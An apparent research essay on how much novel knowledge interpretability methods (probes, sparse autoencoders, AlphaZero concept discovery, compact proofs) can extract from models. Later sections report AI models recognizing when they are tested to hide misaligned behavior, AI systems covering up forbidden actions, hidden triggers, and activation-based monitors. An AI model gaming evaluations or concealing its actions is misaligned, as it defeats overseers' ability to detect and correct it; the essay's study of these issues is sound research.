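But a probe needs labels, and people can't label what they don't know. Probes are therefore useful for finding rare knowledge but much less useful for finding unknown knowledge, unless the labels come from something other than human understanding. Medical outcomes can serve as labels, since patients have a disease whether or not anyone knows its signs. The model's own choices can also serve as labels, as they did in the best-known extraction of new knowledge from a model.

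### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses those estimates to explore possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the network for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

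They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that a vector in one layer can represent. To find such vectors without human labels, they used the search. For a given position, it produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it considers worse. If a plan lies behind the preferred line, some concept should be more strongly present along that line than along the others. Let z_t⁺ be the network's activation after t moves of the preferred line and z_t⁻ the activation after t moves of a worse one. The concept vector v is the solution to

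minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every t

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimizing it makes most entries zero, which is meant to remove irrelevant information. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so in practice the difference presumably has to exceed some margin. Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something. They also compared the preferred line with worse lines that branch off one or more moves later. Each comparison adds constraints and makes it less likely that v mixes several concepts.

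"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" used positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. Concepts that explain the stronger version's choice were probably learned late in training.

To choose which layers to search for concepts, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network and compared the activations with those for positions from grandmasters' games. At layer 19, the activations spanned 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's positions and 7,857 for the human ones. At layer 23, which helps select the move, they spanned 6,771 and 6,544. The raw board positions spanned nearly the same number of dimensions in both sets, 728 and 730. The network therefore seems to represent more in AlphaZero's games than in human ones at these two layers, so the researchers focused their search there.

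Most candidate vectors were useless for teaching, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. One tested whether another network could learn the concept. They collected prototypes, which are positions where the concept vector satisfies the same inequalities. For a student, they looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. Requiring such a student eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. In one example, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play to reach.

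Students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less than those that trained on prototypes. But training on prototypes also made students better at random positions, so part of the benefit may come from prototypes being good training material in general rather than from the particular concept.

The other filter measured novelty. Let u_1, …, u_k be k basis vectors for the activations from human games, and w_1, …, w_k the same for AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is the difference between two reconstruction errors:

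novelty(v) = min ‖v − Σ β_i u_i‖² − min ‖v − Σ γ_i w_i‖²

where each minimum is over the coefficients. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games are a better basis for the concept than human games are. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Of every 1,000 original candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. The score measures novelty relative to games that people have played. Players may understand ideas that seldom appear in their games, so it is only a substitute for what people know.

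Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then worked on puzzles for three or four concepts each. They first attempted puzzles without help. Next they saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, with no labels or explanations. Finally, they attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
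|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two.

One puzzle shows what the grandmasters were learning. A grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. White later gives up the queen for two lesser pieces and continues to develop calmly. White stands better because the pawn's advance to h6 has exposed Black's king, and would otherwise be losing. Players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the grandmaster called the ideas in this puzzle's concept useful and "not natural". The same player went from solving none of four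 puzzles on the concept to solving two of four.

The study is good evidence that a network's activations contain usable knowledge that the best human players lack, but weaker evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. Each grandmaster saw only a few puzzles, which may have differed in difficulty, and no comparison group studied AlphaZero's moves from unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may have primed the players to look for stranger moves in general, although they think top players are less susceptible to this.

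The method searched the raw activations directly, without a dictionary, so it had no reconstruction error in which a concept could be lost. It could still miss concepts that don't correspond to a single direction, or that don't help explain why AlphaZero chooses one line over another. Schut and colleagues did not examine what an SAE would have left unexplained, so we don't know whether an SAE trained on layer 19 would have had features for these 13 concepts or left them in its error.

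These concepts are also new in two of the three senses. People didn't know them, and researchers found them through plans that AlphaZero worked out by searching. They need not be rare in AlphaZero's experience. In fact, each one had to apply to many positions, because the method used prototypes to teach it.

### Discoveries in biological models

The clearest biological case involves a very strong signal. Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, built a model called Pleiades that can detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA circulating in the blood. Goodfire studied the model's internals and reported in January 2026 that the lengths of the fragments dominated its decisions. According to the trade publication GEN, fragment patterns reflect how cells packed their DNA and how those cells died. Goodfire then used its finding to build a simple classifier that people can understand. On an independent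 group of patients, the classifier generalized better than the types of biomarker already in the literature.

Goodfire's *Life Sciences* calls the Pleiades result the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The result fits the argument that knowledge new to scientists can be common and strong, since every blood sample contains fragments whose lengths can be measured. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites the work as an example of extracting concepts by dictionary learning. However, the result doesn't depend on a complete dictionary, because the researchers tested the classifier on new patients. Nobody seems to have checked whether the part of Pleiades they left unexplained contains further signals.

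In July 2025, Anthropic reviewed several studies of protein and DNA models that relied mainly on dictionaries. One of them, InterPLM, trained an SAE with 10,420 features on a small protein model. One feature responds to the Nudix box, a sequence pattern found in certain enzymes. It also responded strongly to a protein that the database Swiss-Prot did not list as having the pattern. The protein's structure and another database confirmed that the pattern is present. This is a correction to Swiss-Prot, but a modest one, because biologists already knew the pattern and the other database had already recorded it in that protein.

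An SAE feature from Evo 2, a DNA model with 7 billion parameters, went somewhat further. The feature, one of 32,768, was active on prophages, which are viral genomes embedded in bacterial DNA. It was also active in regions that nobody had annotated as viral but that contained genes typical of prophages. The same feature responded to the stretches of viral DNA that bacteria store as a kind of immune memory. It stayed active when researchers scrambled the stored viral sequences but not when they scrambled the repeats between them, so it evidently responds to the storage system rather than the viruses themselves. According to the review, this suggests that the model learned how the storage system and the viruses are related.

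The features that come closest to unknown biology are ones that nobody can yet interpret. InterProt, a study of a larger protein model, found some features that helped predict how well a widely used line of hamster cells produces a protein but had no clear biological meaning. They might reflect a mechanism that biologists haven't described, or a statistical quirk of the data. Researchers can find such features with a dictionary, but they need an experiment to tell which explanation is right.

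All three of these studies used dictionaries, and the review doesn't report what their SAEs left unexplained. It does describe an indirect check from a fourth study, in which the structure-prediction model ESMFold could still predict protein structures from reconstructions with only 8 to 32 active features. The information those reconstructions left out was therefore mostly unnecessary for predicting structure, but it could matter for other properties of a protein.

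In the largest of these surveys, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained SAEs on 30 layers of Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells, and obtained more than 107,000 features. Depending on the layer and model, 29 to 59% of the features matched entries in databases of known biology. The others could be discoveries, but they could also be artifacts of training or familiar biology that the databases describe in another way.

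Kendiukhov also looked for knowledge of which genes control which others, as opposed to which tend to be active together, and found very little. Using data from several tissues helped only slightly, with 5 of 48 regulatory proteins passing the test. He concludes that the limitation lies in the models' representations. He may be right, but failing to find this knowledge with a dictionary isn't enough to show that, because the knowledge could be in the reconstruction error. Someone would also have to look for it in the raw activations.

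### Successes come from what was visible

These successes show that some of a model's new knowledge lies outside the remainder, but they give very little evidence of how much lies within it, because a study that reads an SAE's features can only make discoveries among those features. Suppose one model contains 25 regularities that people don't know, another contains 1,000, and each model's SAE dictionary has features for 20 of them. Researchers who read the two dictionaries would make the same number of discoveries, although the first model's remainder would hold 5 unknown regularities and the second's would hold 980.

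The need to confirm discoveries also tends to bias published successes toward what people already know. The Nudix finding was convincing because a second database confirmed it. The uninterpreted features from InterProt have no such confirmation, so they are a weaker result even if they are more novel. The AlphaZero study avoided part of this problem by using the model's own preferences and then testing people. But it kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, which would exclude any too complicated to teach that way.

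A short list of discoveries is also weak evidence that dictionaries contain little that is new, because few teams have looked. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* points out that researchers mostly judge scientific models by how well they predict, and seldom treat them as sources of new concepts.

### What probes recover and dictionaries lose

A fairer comparison is to probe for the same information in the raw activations and in the SAE's features. If a probe does better on the raw activations, the SAE may have lost some of that information. This can only be done for concepts people can label, so it doesn't directly measure unknown knowledge.

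In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, for tasks such as recognizing front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and places in Manhattan. For each dataset, they trained standard classifiers on activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and others on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They scored each classifier by the probability that it would rank a random positive example above a random negative one.

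They then simulated picking the best method for each dataset using validation data. When SAE probes were among the options, one was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the results were slightly worse on average. SAE probes also gave no consistent advantage when there were few examples, when one class was much rarer than the other or when many labels were wrong. Probes on the raw activations generally did better when the type of text changed. One SAE feature recognized the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but it scored only 0.64 on French text and wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

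Increasing the dictionary from about 16,000 features to a million made little difference, but SAEs with more active features per token did better. If missing features were the main problem, larger dictionaries should have helped, so the limit on active features seems to matter more for these concepts. But the labels cover familiar concepts that are easy to name, and a larger dictionary might still help with rare ones.

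*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) also identifies the limit as a source of loss. Its SAE had 512,000 features but kept only the 64 strongest for each token. To see what this discarded, the researchers also trained probes on the feature strengths from before the selection. When they took each feature's maximum over the whole text, these probes did about as well as probes trained on the strengths from after the selection. A feature too weak to be kept on one token may be strong enough on another.

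Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, studied a single concept in more depth. They trained probes to recognize harmful requests in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and tested them on new datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are phrasings meant to get around a model's safeguards. A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect even on the new datasets, while the best single SAE feature did worse. Combining five or more features closed most of the gap, but usually not all of it on the new datasets. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations helped considerably, which suggests that part of the gap came from the text they were originally trained on.

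In their most direct measurement, they compared a probe on the raw activations with one on the SAE's full reconstruction. The probe on the reconstruction generally did slightly worse. Since it isn't restricted to a few features, the gap reflects information that is missing from the reconstruction or harder to read there. An SAE therefore loses only a little for a concept as common and important as harmful intent. The same comparison across concepts ranging from common to very rare would be more informative here, but nobody has reported it.

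Samuel Marks, who helped introduce sparse feature circuits, raised a good objection to reading more into these results. In a discussion of the DeepMind work, he argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes. He sees the experiments as testing whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether the SAE misses anything. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly accept that even knowing the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage.

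Another reader raised a point that bears directly on novelty. A model's own concept may differ slightly from the human one. If an SAE has a feature for the model's version, a probe that uses it will make mistakes according to the human labels, although the feature describes the model correctly. The SAE would then lose the comparison precisely because it had found something people don't have a word for. Kantamneni and colleagues found a small example of a feature that was better than its labels. It was active on ungrammatical sentences, and it appeared to disagree with a standard grammar dataset. Three language models, voting on 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, judged a quarter of the labels to be wrong. On the mislabeled sentences, this one feature did better than either kind of probe. (A probe on the raw activations could also have revealed that the dataset had errors.)

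### A direct test for concentration

A more direct way to find out whether novel knowledge is concentrated in the remainder is to compare how much of a fact's effect the error carries with how large the error is. The measure would be

R = (error's share of the effect) / (error's share of the variance)

A value above 1 means that the error matters more for the fact than its size would suggest. The test should use a model whose training text is public, so that researchers can count how often each fact appears and compare the values for common and rare facts. Pythia is one such model, and researchers have already trained SAEs for it.

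For each fact, they would take two prompts that differ only in their subject, such as two towns in different countries. The number m is the log-probability of the first town's country minus that of the second's. At one layer, the activation for the first town is a reconstruction S plus an error e, and for the second it is S′ plus e′. The researchers can run the first prompt with any combination of the two. The error's share of the effect is then

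½ · [m(S, e) − m(S, e′) + m(S′, e) − m(S′, e′)] / [m(S, e) − m(S′, e′)]

Suppose m is 4 with the original activation, 2 with only the error swapped, −1.2 with only the reconstruction swapped and −4 with both swapped. Swapping the error lowers m by 2 when the reconstruction is original and by 2.8 when it is swapped. The average is 2.4 out of a total change of 8, so the error's share of the effect is 0.3. If its share of the variance on these tokens is 0.2, then R = 1.5.

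The formula averages two cases because the effects of different parts don't simply add up. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) used the separate effects of several SAE features on a set of exam questions to predict their joint effect. The residual was 0.64 and fell to 0.39 when the prediction also included pairs of features. Across six SAEs for one site in Gemma 3 1B, the paper also found almost no correlation between FVU and errors in predicting joint effects. So FVU can't replace a measurement of the effect, and an experiment has to measure both.

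If rare knowledge were concentrated in the remainder, R would rise as facts became rarer. A value above 1 for rare facts would not be enough to show this, because R could be high for common facts too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes one way this can happen. In a 2024 study, the direction with the most variance at one site had no effect on the model's behavior after the first token. An ordinary SAE still used 593 features for it, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two. If much of the variance in a reconstruction doesn't affect the model's behavior, the error will look important by comparison for every fact.

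As with the subject-verb agreement circuit, researchers would also have to check that the error isn't just the missing part of active features. They would need to check for features that fail to activate, too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a toy experiment in which 22 features in a well-trained dictionary closely matched true concepts, but two of them never activated when their concept was present. Those two concepts were left in the error even though the dictionary contained them.

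If R is high, training a second SAE on text with many extra examples of the rare facts would help explain why. If R then fell to the level for common facts, the first SAE had seen too few examples. If it stayed high, the model probably represents rare facts in a form that SAEs handle badly. The Claude 3 Sonnet study could not distinguish between these explanations.

No one seems to have published results from this test. If the frequency argument is right, R should be high for rare facts that have a direction of their own, and lower for rare combinations of common concepts. The argument doesn't imply either result for knowledge that is common in the data but unknown to people. Researchers could test that case with the AlphaZero concepts by training SAEs on layers 19 and 23, splitting each position's activation into reconstruction and error, and measuring which part leads the network to select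 the moves that the grandmasters had to learn.

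## How complete knowledge extraction needs to be

Nobody has measured how much of a model's novel knowledge lies in the part that decompositions leave unexplained. How much this uncertainty matters depends on what people want to claim after studying a model. They need to see very little of the model to claim they found one new fact, but they need every step to claim they extracted a whole procedure. To claim that they missed nothing important, they need to see almost everything or be able to limit what the rest could do.

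### Finding one new fact

Suppose a model has learned 500 facts that are new to people, and an experiment could confirm any of them without using the model. A decomposition makes each fact visible with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is visible is

1 − (1 − p)^500

A decomposition that hides 99% of a model's new knowledge would still almost certainly reveal some of it if the model has learned enough new facts. For example, if there are 500 new facts and each independently has a 1% chance of being visible, the chance that at least one is visible is 99.3%, and on average five are.

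Current dictionaries may cover at most about 3% of a model's concepts, judging by figures in Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He writes that Anthropic, the company he heads, found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may have a billion or more concepts.

However, p has to be the average chance that a new fact is visible. If a decomposition shows 1% of everything a model knows but only one in 10,000 of the new facts, the chance of seeing at least one new fact falls to about 5%. Unequal visibility among the new facts isn't a problem by itself. If ten of the 500 facts each have a 50% chance of being visible and the other 490 have no chance, the average is still 1% and the chance of seeing at least one is 99.9%.

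Correlation is a bigger problem. An SAE trained on web text might lack the concepts of an entire field, which would hide all the facts in that field together. The table shows what happens if the 500 facts fall into equal groups, where each group has a 1% chance of being wholly visible and is otherwise wholly hidden.

| Groups | Facts per group | Chance of seeing at least one fact |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 99.3% |
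| 50 | 10 | 39.5% |
| 10 | 50 | 9.6% |
| 1 | 500 | 1.0% |

The average number of visible facts is five in every row, but when the correlation is strong, researchers usually see none and occasionally see a great many. They can reduce the risk of seeing none by using methods that miss different facts, such as dictionaries trained on different fields or direct searches of the raw activations. A larger dictionary trained on the same text would probably help less.

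Someone also has to pick out the new facts from everything else that is visible. Suppose one candidate in 200 is a real discovery, and an experiment wrongly confirms 5% of the others. Testing all 200 would produce about ten false discoveries along with the real one. Repeating each positive result in an independent experiment would cut the expected false discoveries to about 0.5. For this kind of claim, the main difficulty is choosing and testing candidates. The AlphaZero study and the discoveries in biological models succeeded without anything close to a complete account of the network.

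### Recovering a whole procedure

Learning how a model does something is harder than finding a single fact, because it requires finding every step. If a decomposition captures each step of a procedure with probability c, independently of the others, it captures all n steps with probability c^n. With 90% coverage of each step, it captures a full ten-step procedure 35% of the time. Raising that to 90% would require about 99% coverage of each step. With the 3% coverage from Amodei's figures, the chance would be about 6 in 10^16. That estimate is far too pessimistic for most real procedures, since many of their steps use common concepts that dictionaries cover well.

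If the ten steps are always visible or hidden together, the chance of recovering the procedure is 90% instead of 35%. But the steps are unlikely to be equally visible. Suppose nine familiar steps each have a 99% chance of being visible and one unfamiliar step has a 20% chance. Average coverage is then 91%, but the chance of recovering all ten is only 18%. The missing step is usually the unfamiliar one, which is the one worth learning.

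Neither FVU nor the completeness score of an attribution graph gives the value of c, because a decomposition can do well on both and still miss a particular step.

People can sometimes work out missing steps themselves. At 90% coverage, there is a 39% chance that exactly one of the ten steps is missing. If people can always work out a single missing step, their chance of getting the whole procedure rises from 35% to 74%. If they can always work out up to two, it rises to 93%.

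How hard it is to fill gaps in extracted knowledge depends on what people can test. Suppose a chemist has learned a synthesis method from a model but is missing three steps, each with 20 plausible options. If the chemist can check the product of each step separately, 60 experiments are enough to try every option. If the chemist can check only the final product, there are 20³ = 8,000 combinations to test.

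People can use tests to repair a gap in an explanation only if they notice the gap. An error node marks where an explanation stops, but when a cross-layer transcoder skips a step, there may be no sign that anything is missing. The tests also have to include cases where a wrong step would fail, because a lookup table will pass any test drawn from the cases it covers.

The repaired step may differ from the model's own, but this doesn't matter if the claim is only that the procedure works. Goodfire tested its simple Alzheimer's classifier on new patients, and the result would hold even if Pleiades combined the same signals in some other way. To claim that the model itself works this way, researchers also have to change the model's activations and check that the effects match.

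### Claiming that nothing important was missed

No experiment outside a model can confirm that people have found everything important inside it. Safety researchers often need to make that claim, for example to rule out a hidden trigger for harmful behavior. Scientists sometimes need to make it too, as Kendiukhov did when he concluded that two models of gene activity contain little knowledge of gene regulation.

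The obvious way to bound the failure rate is to check a sample. If researchers examine 300 randomly chosen cases and find no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If the true rate were q, the chance of finding no failures would be (1 − q)^300, which is 5% when q is about 1%.

But the bound covers only the population from which they drew the sample. If they sampled features from a dictionary that covers 80% of what matters, the checks say nothing about the other 20%. The overall failure rate could be as high as

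0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%

and no number of further checks on the same dictionary could bring this limit below 20%. The bound also assumes that every check would detect a failure. If each check has only a 50% chance of doing so, the limit for the sampled population doubles to 2%.

A failure rate of 1% may be far too high. In a dictionary of ten million features, it would allow 100,000 failures, and any one of them could be the hidden trigger. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million checks without a failure.

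Choosing prompts involves the same difficulty. testingthewaters argues that the evidence for readable neurons depends heavily on which texts Goodfire used, since a good explanation should predict what a model does in new situations. The post suggests testing explanations on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, tokens known to cause strange behavior, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes that, at a minimum, an explanation should predict the model's behavior better than just reading the prompt does.

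Another approach is to leave the remainder unread and put an upper limit on its effect. The limit has to cover the worst case, because the average effect can be small even when the effect on a few tokens is large. In Delisle and Tan's tests, replacing activations in Gemma 2 9B with reconstructions raised the loss by 0.08 nats on average. An increase of 8 nats on one token in 100, with no change on the others, would give the same average.

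### Proofs that account for the remainder

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned explanations of small models into worst-case guarantees. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all inputs. The explanation is that the attention a number gets grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and the model then copies the number that gets the most attention.

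A proof in this setting is an argument plus a calculation on the model's weights, which together guarantee that

average accuracy ≥ b

The longest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and gives its exact accuracy. Shorter proofs use the explanation to avoid most of that work, but they have to assume that any part of the model the explanation doesn't cover behaves in whatever way lowers accuracy the most.

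Gross and colleagues also estimated how much of the model each proof leaves unexplained, by counting the dimensions of the function space that the proof has to consider. The table shows three of their 102 proof strategies, with guarantees averaged over the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | about 140 trillion | about 1 billion | 99.9% |
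| Separate the model's three main paths | about 34 million | about 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation within each path | about 2 million | about 8,000 | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they rely more on an explanation that is not completely faithful to the model. Each part of the model that doesn't quite fit the explanation lowers the guarantee. Checking those parts case by case can restore the guarantee, but it makes the proof longer. Shortening the proofs weakened the guarantee least when the explanations were most faithful.

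The parts that don't fit can be unimportant in practice and still greatly reduce the accuracy a proof can guarantee. These models also have a direct path from the last number to the output, which contributes almost nothing to their answers. One proof strategy replaced the matrix for this path with a simpler approximation and then had to put an upper bound on the effect of the difference. The guaranteed accuracy was 63% with a careful bound, but about 0.0003% with a cruder one that took about the same amount of computation.

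Gross and colleagues consider the buildup of unexplained errors the main obstacle to larger proofs. Suppose 100 unexplained parts can each shift a score by 1 in either direction. If the directions are random, the total shift is typically about 10, but a proof that includes no information about how the parts combine has to allow for 100. In a deep network, later layers can also amplify the errors of earlier ones, so the guarantee may become worthless even if the actual errors are small.

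Later work has extended the approach but not removed this obstacle. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general way to judge explanations of a model, because accurate and simple explanations should give tight limits and short proofs. It cites follow-up work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Nobody seems to have published such a proof for a language model large enough to be worth learning from.

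A proof also needs a formal statement of what it guarantees. This is easy to write for accuracy on a defined task but hard for a claim like "nothing important was missed." Even the 95.3% guarantee allows the model to be wrong on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs.

For learning from a model, there is a cheaper way to measure what is missing from an explanation of a particular task. People can apply the explanation without the model and compare their results with the model's. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, guessing gives 50%, and the extracted procedure gives 84%. The procedure then accounts for

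(84 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 85%

of the model's advantage over guessing. The other 15% is an estimate of how much useful knowledge about this task people have yet to extract. It is an average, so it can't rule out rare exceptions, but people who want to use the procedure may not need it to.

### The case for full understanding

One reason to want full understanding is to be able to claim that nothing important was missed. That claim requires a whole-model inventory like the one Sharkey and colleagues describe. Olah's comparison with decompiling a program set a similar standard.

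Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's study of how SAE error changes with dictionary size, makes a different argument for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what a model is really doing, especially when several explanations fit its behavior. This argument applies directly to learning procedures. Gao also thinks that claims that the ambitious program is dead are exaggerated, and points to OpenAI's weight-sparse models as progress toward simpler and more faithful circuits.

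A reader commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that no person could hold all of a model's detail in mind, because the world is very detailed and models inherit much of that detail. A weaker aim would be for a person to be able to answer any specific question about the model, given enough time. This seems the more useful standard for learning from a model. Chemists similarly look things up because none of them knows all of chemistry. The decomposition would still have to be complete enough to contain the answer to any such question.

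Amodei wants interpretability to provide a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in an advanced model, including tendencies to deceive and flaws that jailbreaks exploit. In 2025, he expected this within 5 to 10 years and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He sees value in partial progress, calling interpretability "not an all-or-nothing matter" because each advance makes it easier to diagnose problems. He also cites early evidence that interpretability can help explain patterns in DNA and protein data that models predict but people often struggle to understand.

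Cammarata is more hopeful than most about complete understanding. If he is right that a network's own neurons are already readable, researchers could have AI agents run large-scale experiments on them directly, with no reconstruction error. Agents could also run three million spot-checks instead of 300. But they would still be checking only the prompts they had chosen, and would still have to describe how enormous numbers of neurons work together.

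### Google DeepMind's case for partial understanding

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on complete reverse-engineering in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons why even near-complete understanding seems far out of reach. SAEs have a large approximation error that shows no sign of going away. Superposition may spread a computation over several layers. When researchers disable part of a model, the rest often compensates, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Models also increasingly work over many turns and use tools, so an account of how a model produces one token would explain only a small part of what it does. The team sees some progress on models trained to be interpretable, but no sign that such training will become cheap enough for the most advanced models.

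The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and improved the trade-off between error and sparsity, but they didn't know how low the error needed to be, or how to predict from a given error what an SAE could do. They learned far more from testing SAEs on specific tasks, and now argue that researchers should judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by its results on such tasks instead of its approximation error.

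Their main example of partial understanding comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior in these tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognizing when it was being tested. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features worked no better. Nobody had a detailed account of how the model recognized tests.

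*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains such successes by describing networks as having some clear structure that drives most of a model's behavior, and a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Interpretability has succeeded with the clear structure but made little progress on the tail. The team is willing to ignore the tail, or limit its effect, and accept an incomplete understanding.

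For someone who wants to learn from a model, the tail could matter more than this picture implies. An expert's skill often consists largely of knowing exceptions, and a model's advantage over people may come partly from having learned thousands of small regularities that nobody had the patience to collect. People could still learn some of these one at a time, but no short, readable procedure will match the model if most of its advantage comes from them.

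In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda goes further and concludes that the most ambitious vision for the field is probably dead. He can't see researchers ever understanding enough of a model's complexities to give the robust guarantees that some people want. His conclusion is about whether researchers can show that they missed nothing important. It is much weaker evidence against being able to find a new fact or learn a procedure from a model.

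### Objections to the pragmatic approach

Several readers of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to its emphasis on measurable progress. One argued that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world before developing them. The post already accepts that basic science may produce the biggest breakthroughs. Members of the team disagree about how much of it to do, but the team thinks that too many interpretability researchers already choose it because they enjoy it.

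Another commenter doubted that today's models are a good guide to future ones, which may recognize tests and try to defeat them. For example, researchers can sometimes make a current model reveal a secret by writing the first words of its answer, but a more capable model might notice the trick. This commenter would rather study models deliberately trained to have such abilities.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that pragmatic interpretability undermines understanding even when researchers value understanding. Methods based on a model's internals take many resources, but they have to compete with methods that take few and use only the outputs. Work therefore survives if it beats those simpler methods, whether or not it explains the model. The post gives the natural language autoencoder as an example. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given statement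 in its description, and the description can include thoughts that the model never had.

The first and last of these objections matter for learning from a model, because people can't define a test in advance for knowledge they haven't thought of. They can usually test it afterward, though, and the pragmatic approach allows for this. It accepts exploration without a fixed task if the researchers later make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

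### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, the Anthropic team announced that its priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year, almost entirely for safety reasons. According to Lindsey, models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people can rely less on reading it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigating such incidents often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" at the time.

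Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors built on these translations in production, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The team also continues some basic science, including work that describes a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction.

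This decision is about where a team's effort will do the most good in the next 18 months, while models are causing real incidents. It doesn't show that full decomposition is impossible, and it is little evidence about whether people can learn science from a model.

### What this means for learning from models

Knowledge extraction needs to be more complete for safety work than for science. A safety team's whole assessment may be wrong if it misses one dangerous mechanism, while scientists who find only one of the 100 new facts in a model have still learned something. Scientists can also check a fact about proteins in a laboratory, whereas a safety team may have no safe way to test whether a model would behave badly in a situation that has never occurred. Safety teams can therefore have good reason to doubt that decompositions will be complete enough for them, even though scientists can use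 the same decompositions successfully.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes SAEs as a powerful tool for finding unexpected things in a model. This is fairly encouraging for someone who wants new knowledge, because that is what they need to find.

The changes in priorities could still slow this work, because finding rare concepts requires larger or more efficient dictionaries, and the teams with access to the most capable models now have less reason to build them. Monitors that translate activations into text may also help scientists, but a monitor that detects deception well may not be good at describing an unfamiliar chemical regularity.

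The pragmatic approach also suggests a way to measure visibility, the main unknown in the arithmetic above. Researchers could train a model on documents that contain 500 invented regularities, some common and some rare, and ask a team that doesn't know them to recover as many as possible. This would show how visibility changes with frequency and whether related facts tend to be found or missed together. Researchers have already used a similar design to test whether people can discover a model's hidden goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that the teams in that study could search the training documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a clever text search. It also warns that models trained for an experiment can have quirks that other models lack. Facts added in a short final round of training might be easier to find than facts a model has learned gradually from the world.

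### Asking the running model

People can also fill the gaps in a decomposition by asking the model questions. This is a problem for microscope AI, which is meant to replace deployment, because people who need the model's answers are using it partly as an oracle.

Researchers already run models to study them. They train SAEs on activations recorded while the model processes text, and the AlphaZero study relied on the program's own search for good moves. Recording activations on a fixed set of texts doesn't require anyone to read or trust what the model writes, but asking the model to explain a missing step means relying on an answer that could be mistaken or misleading.

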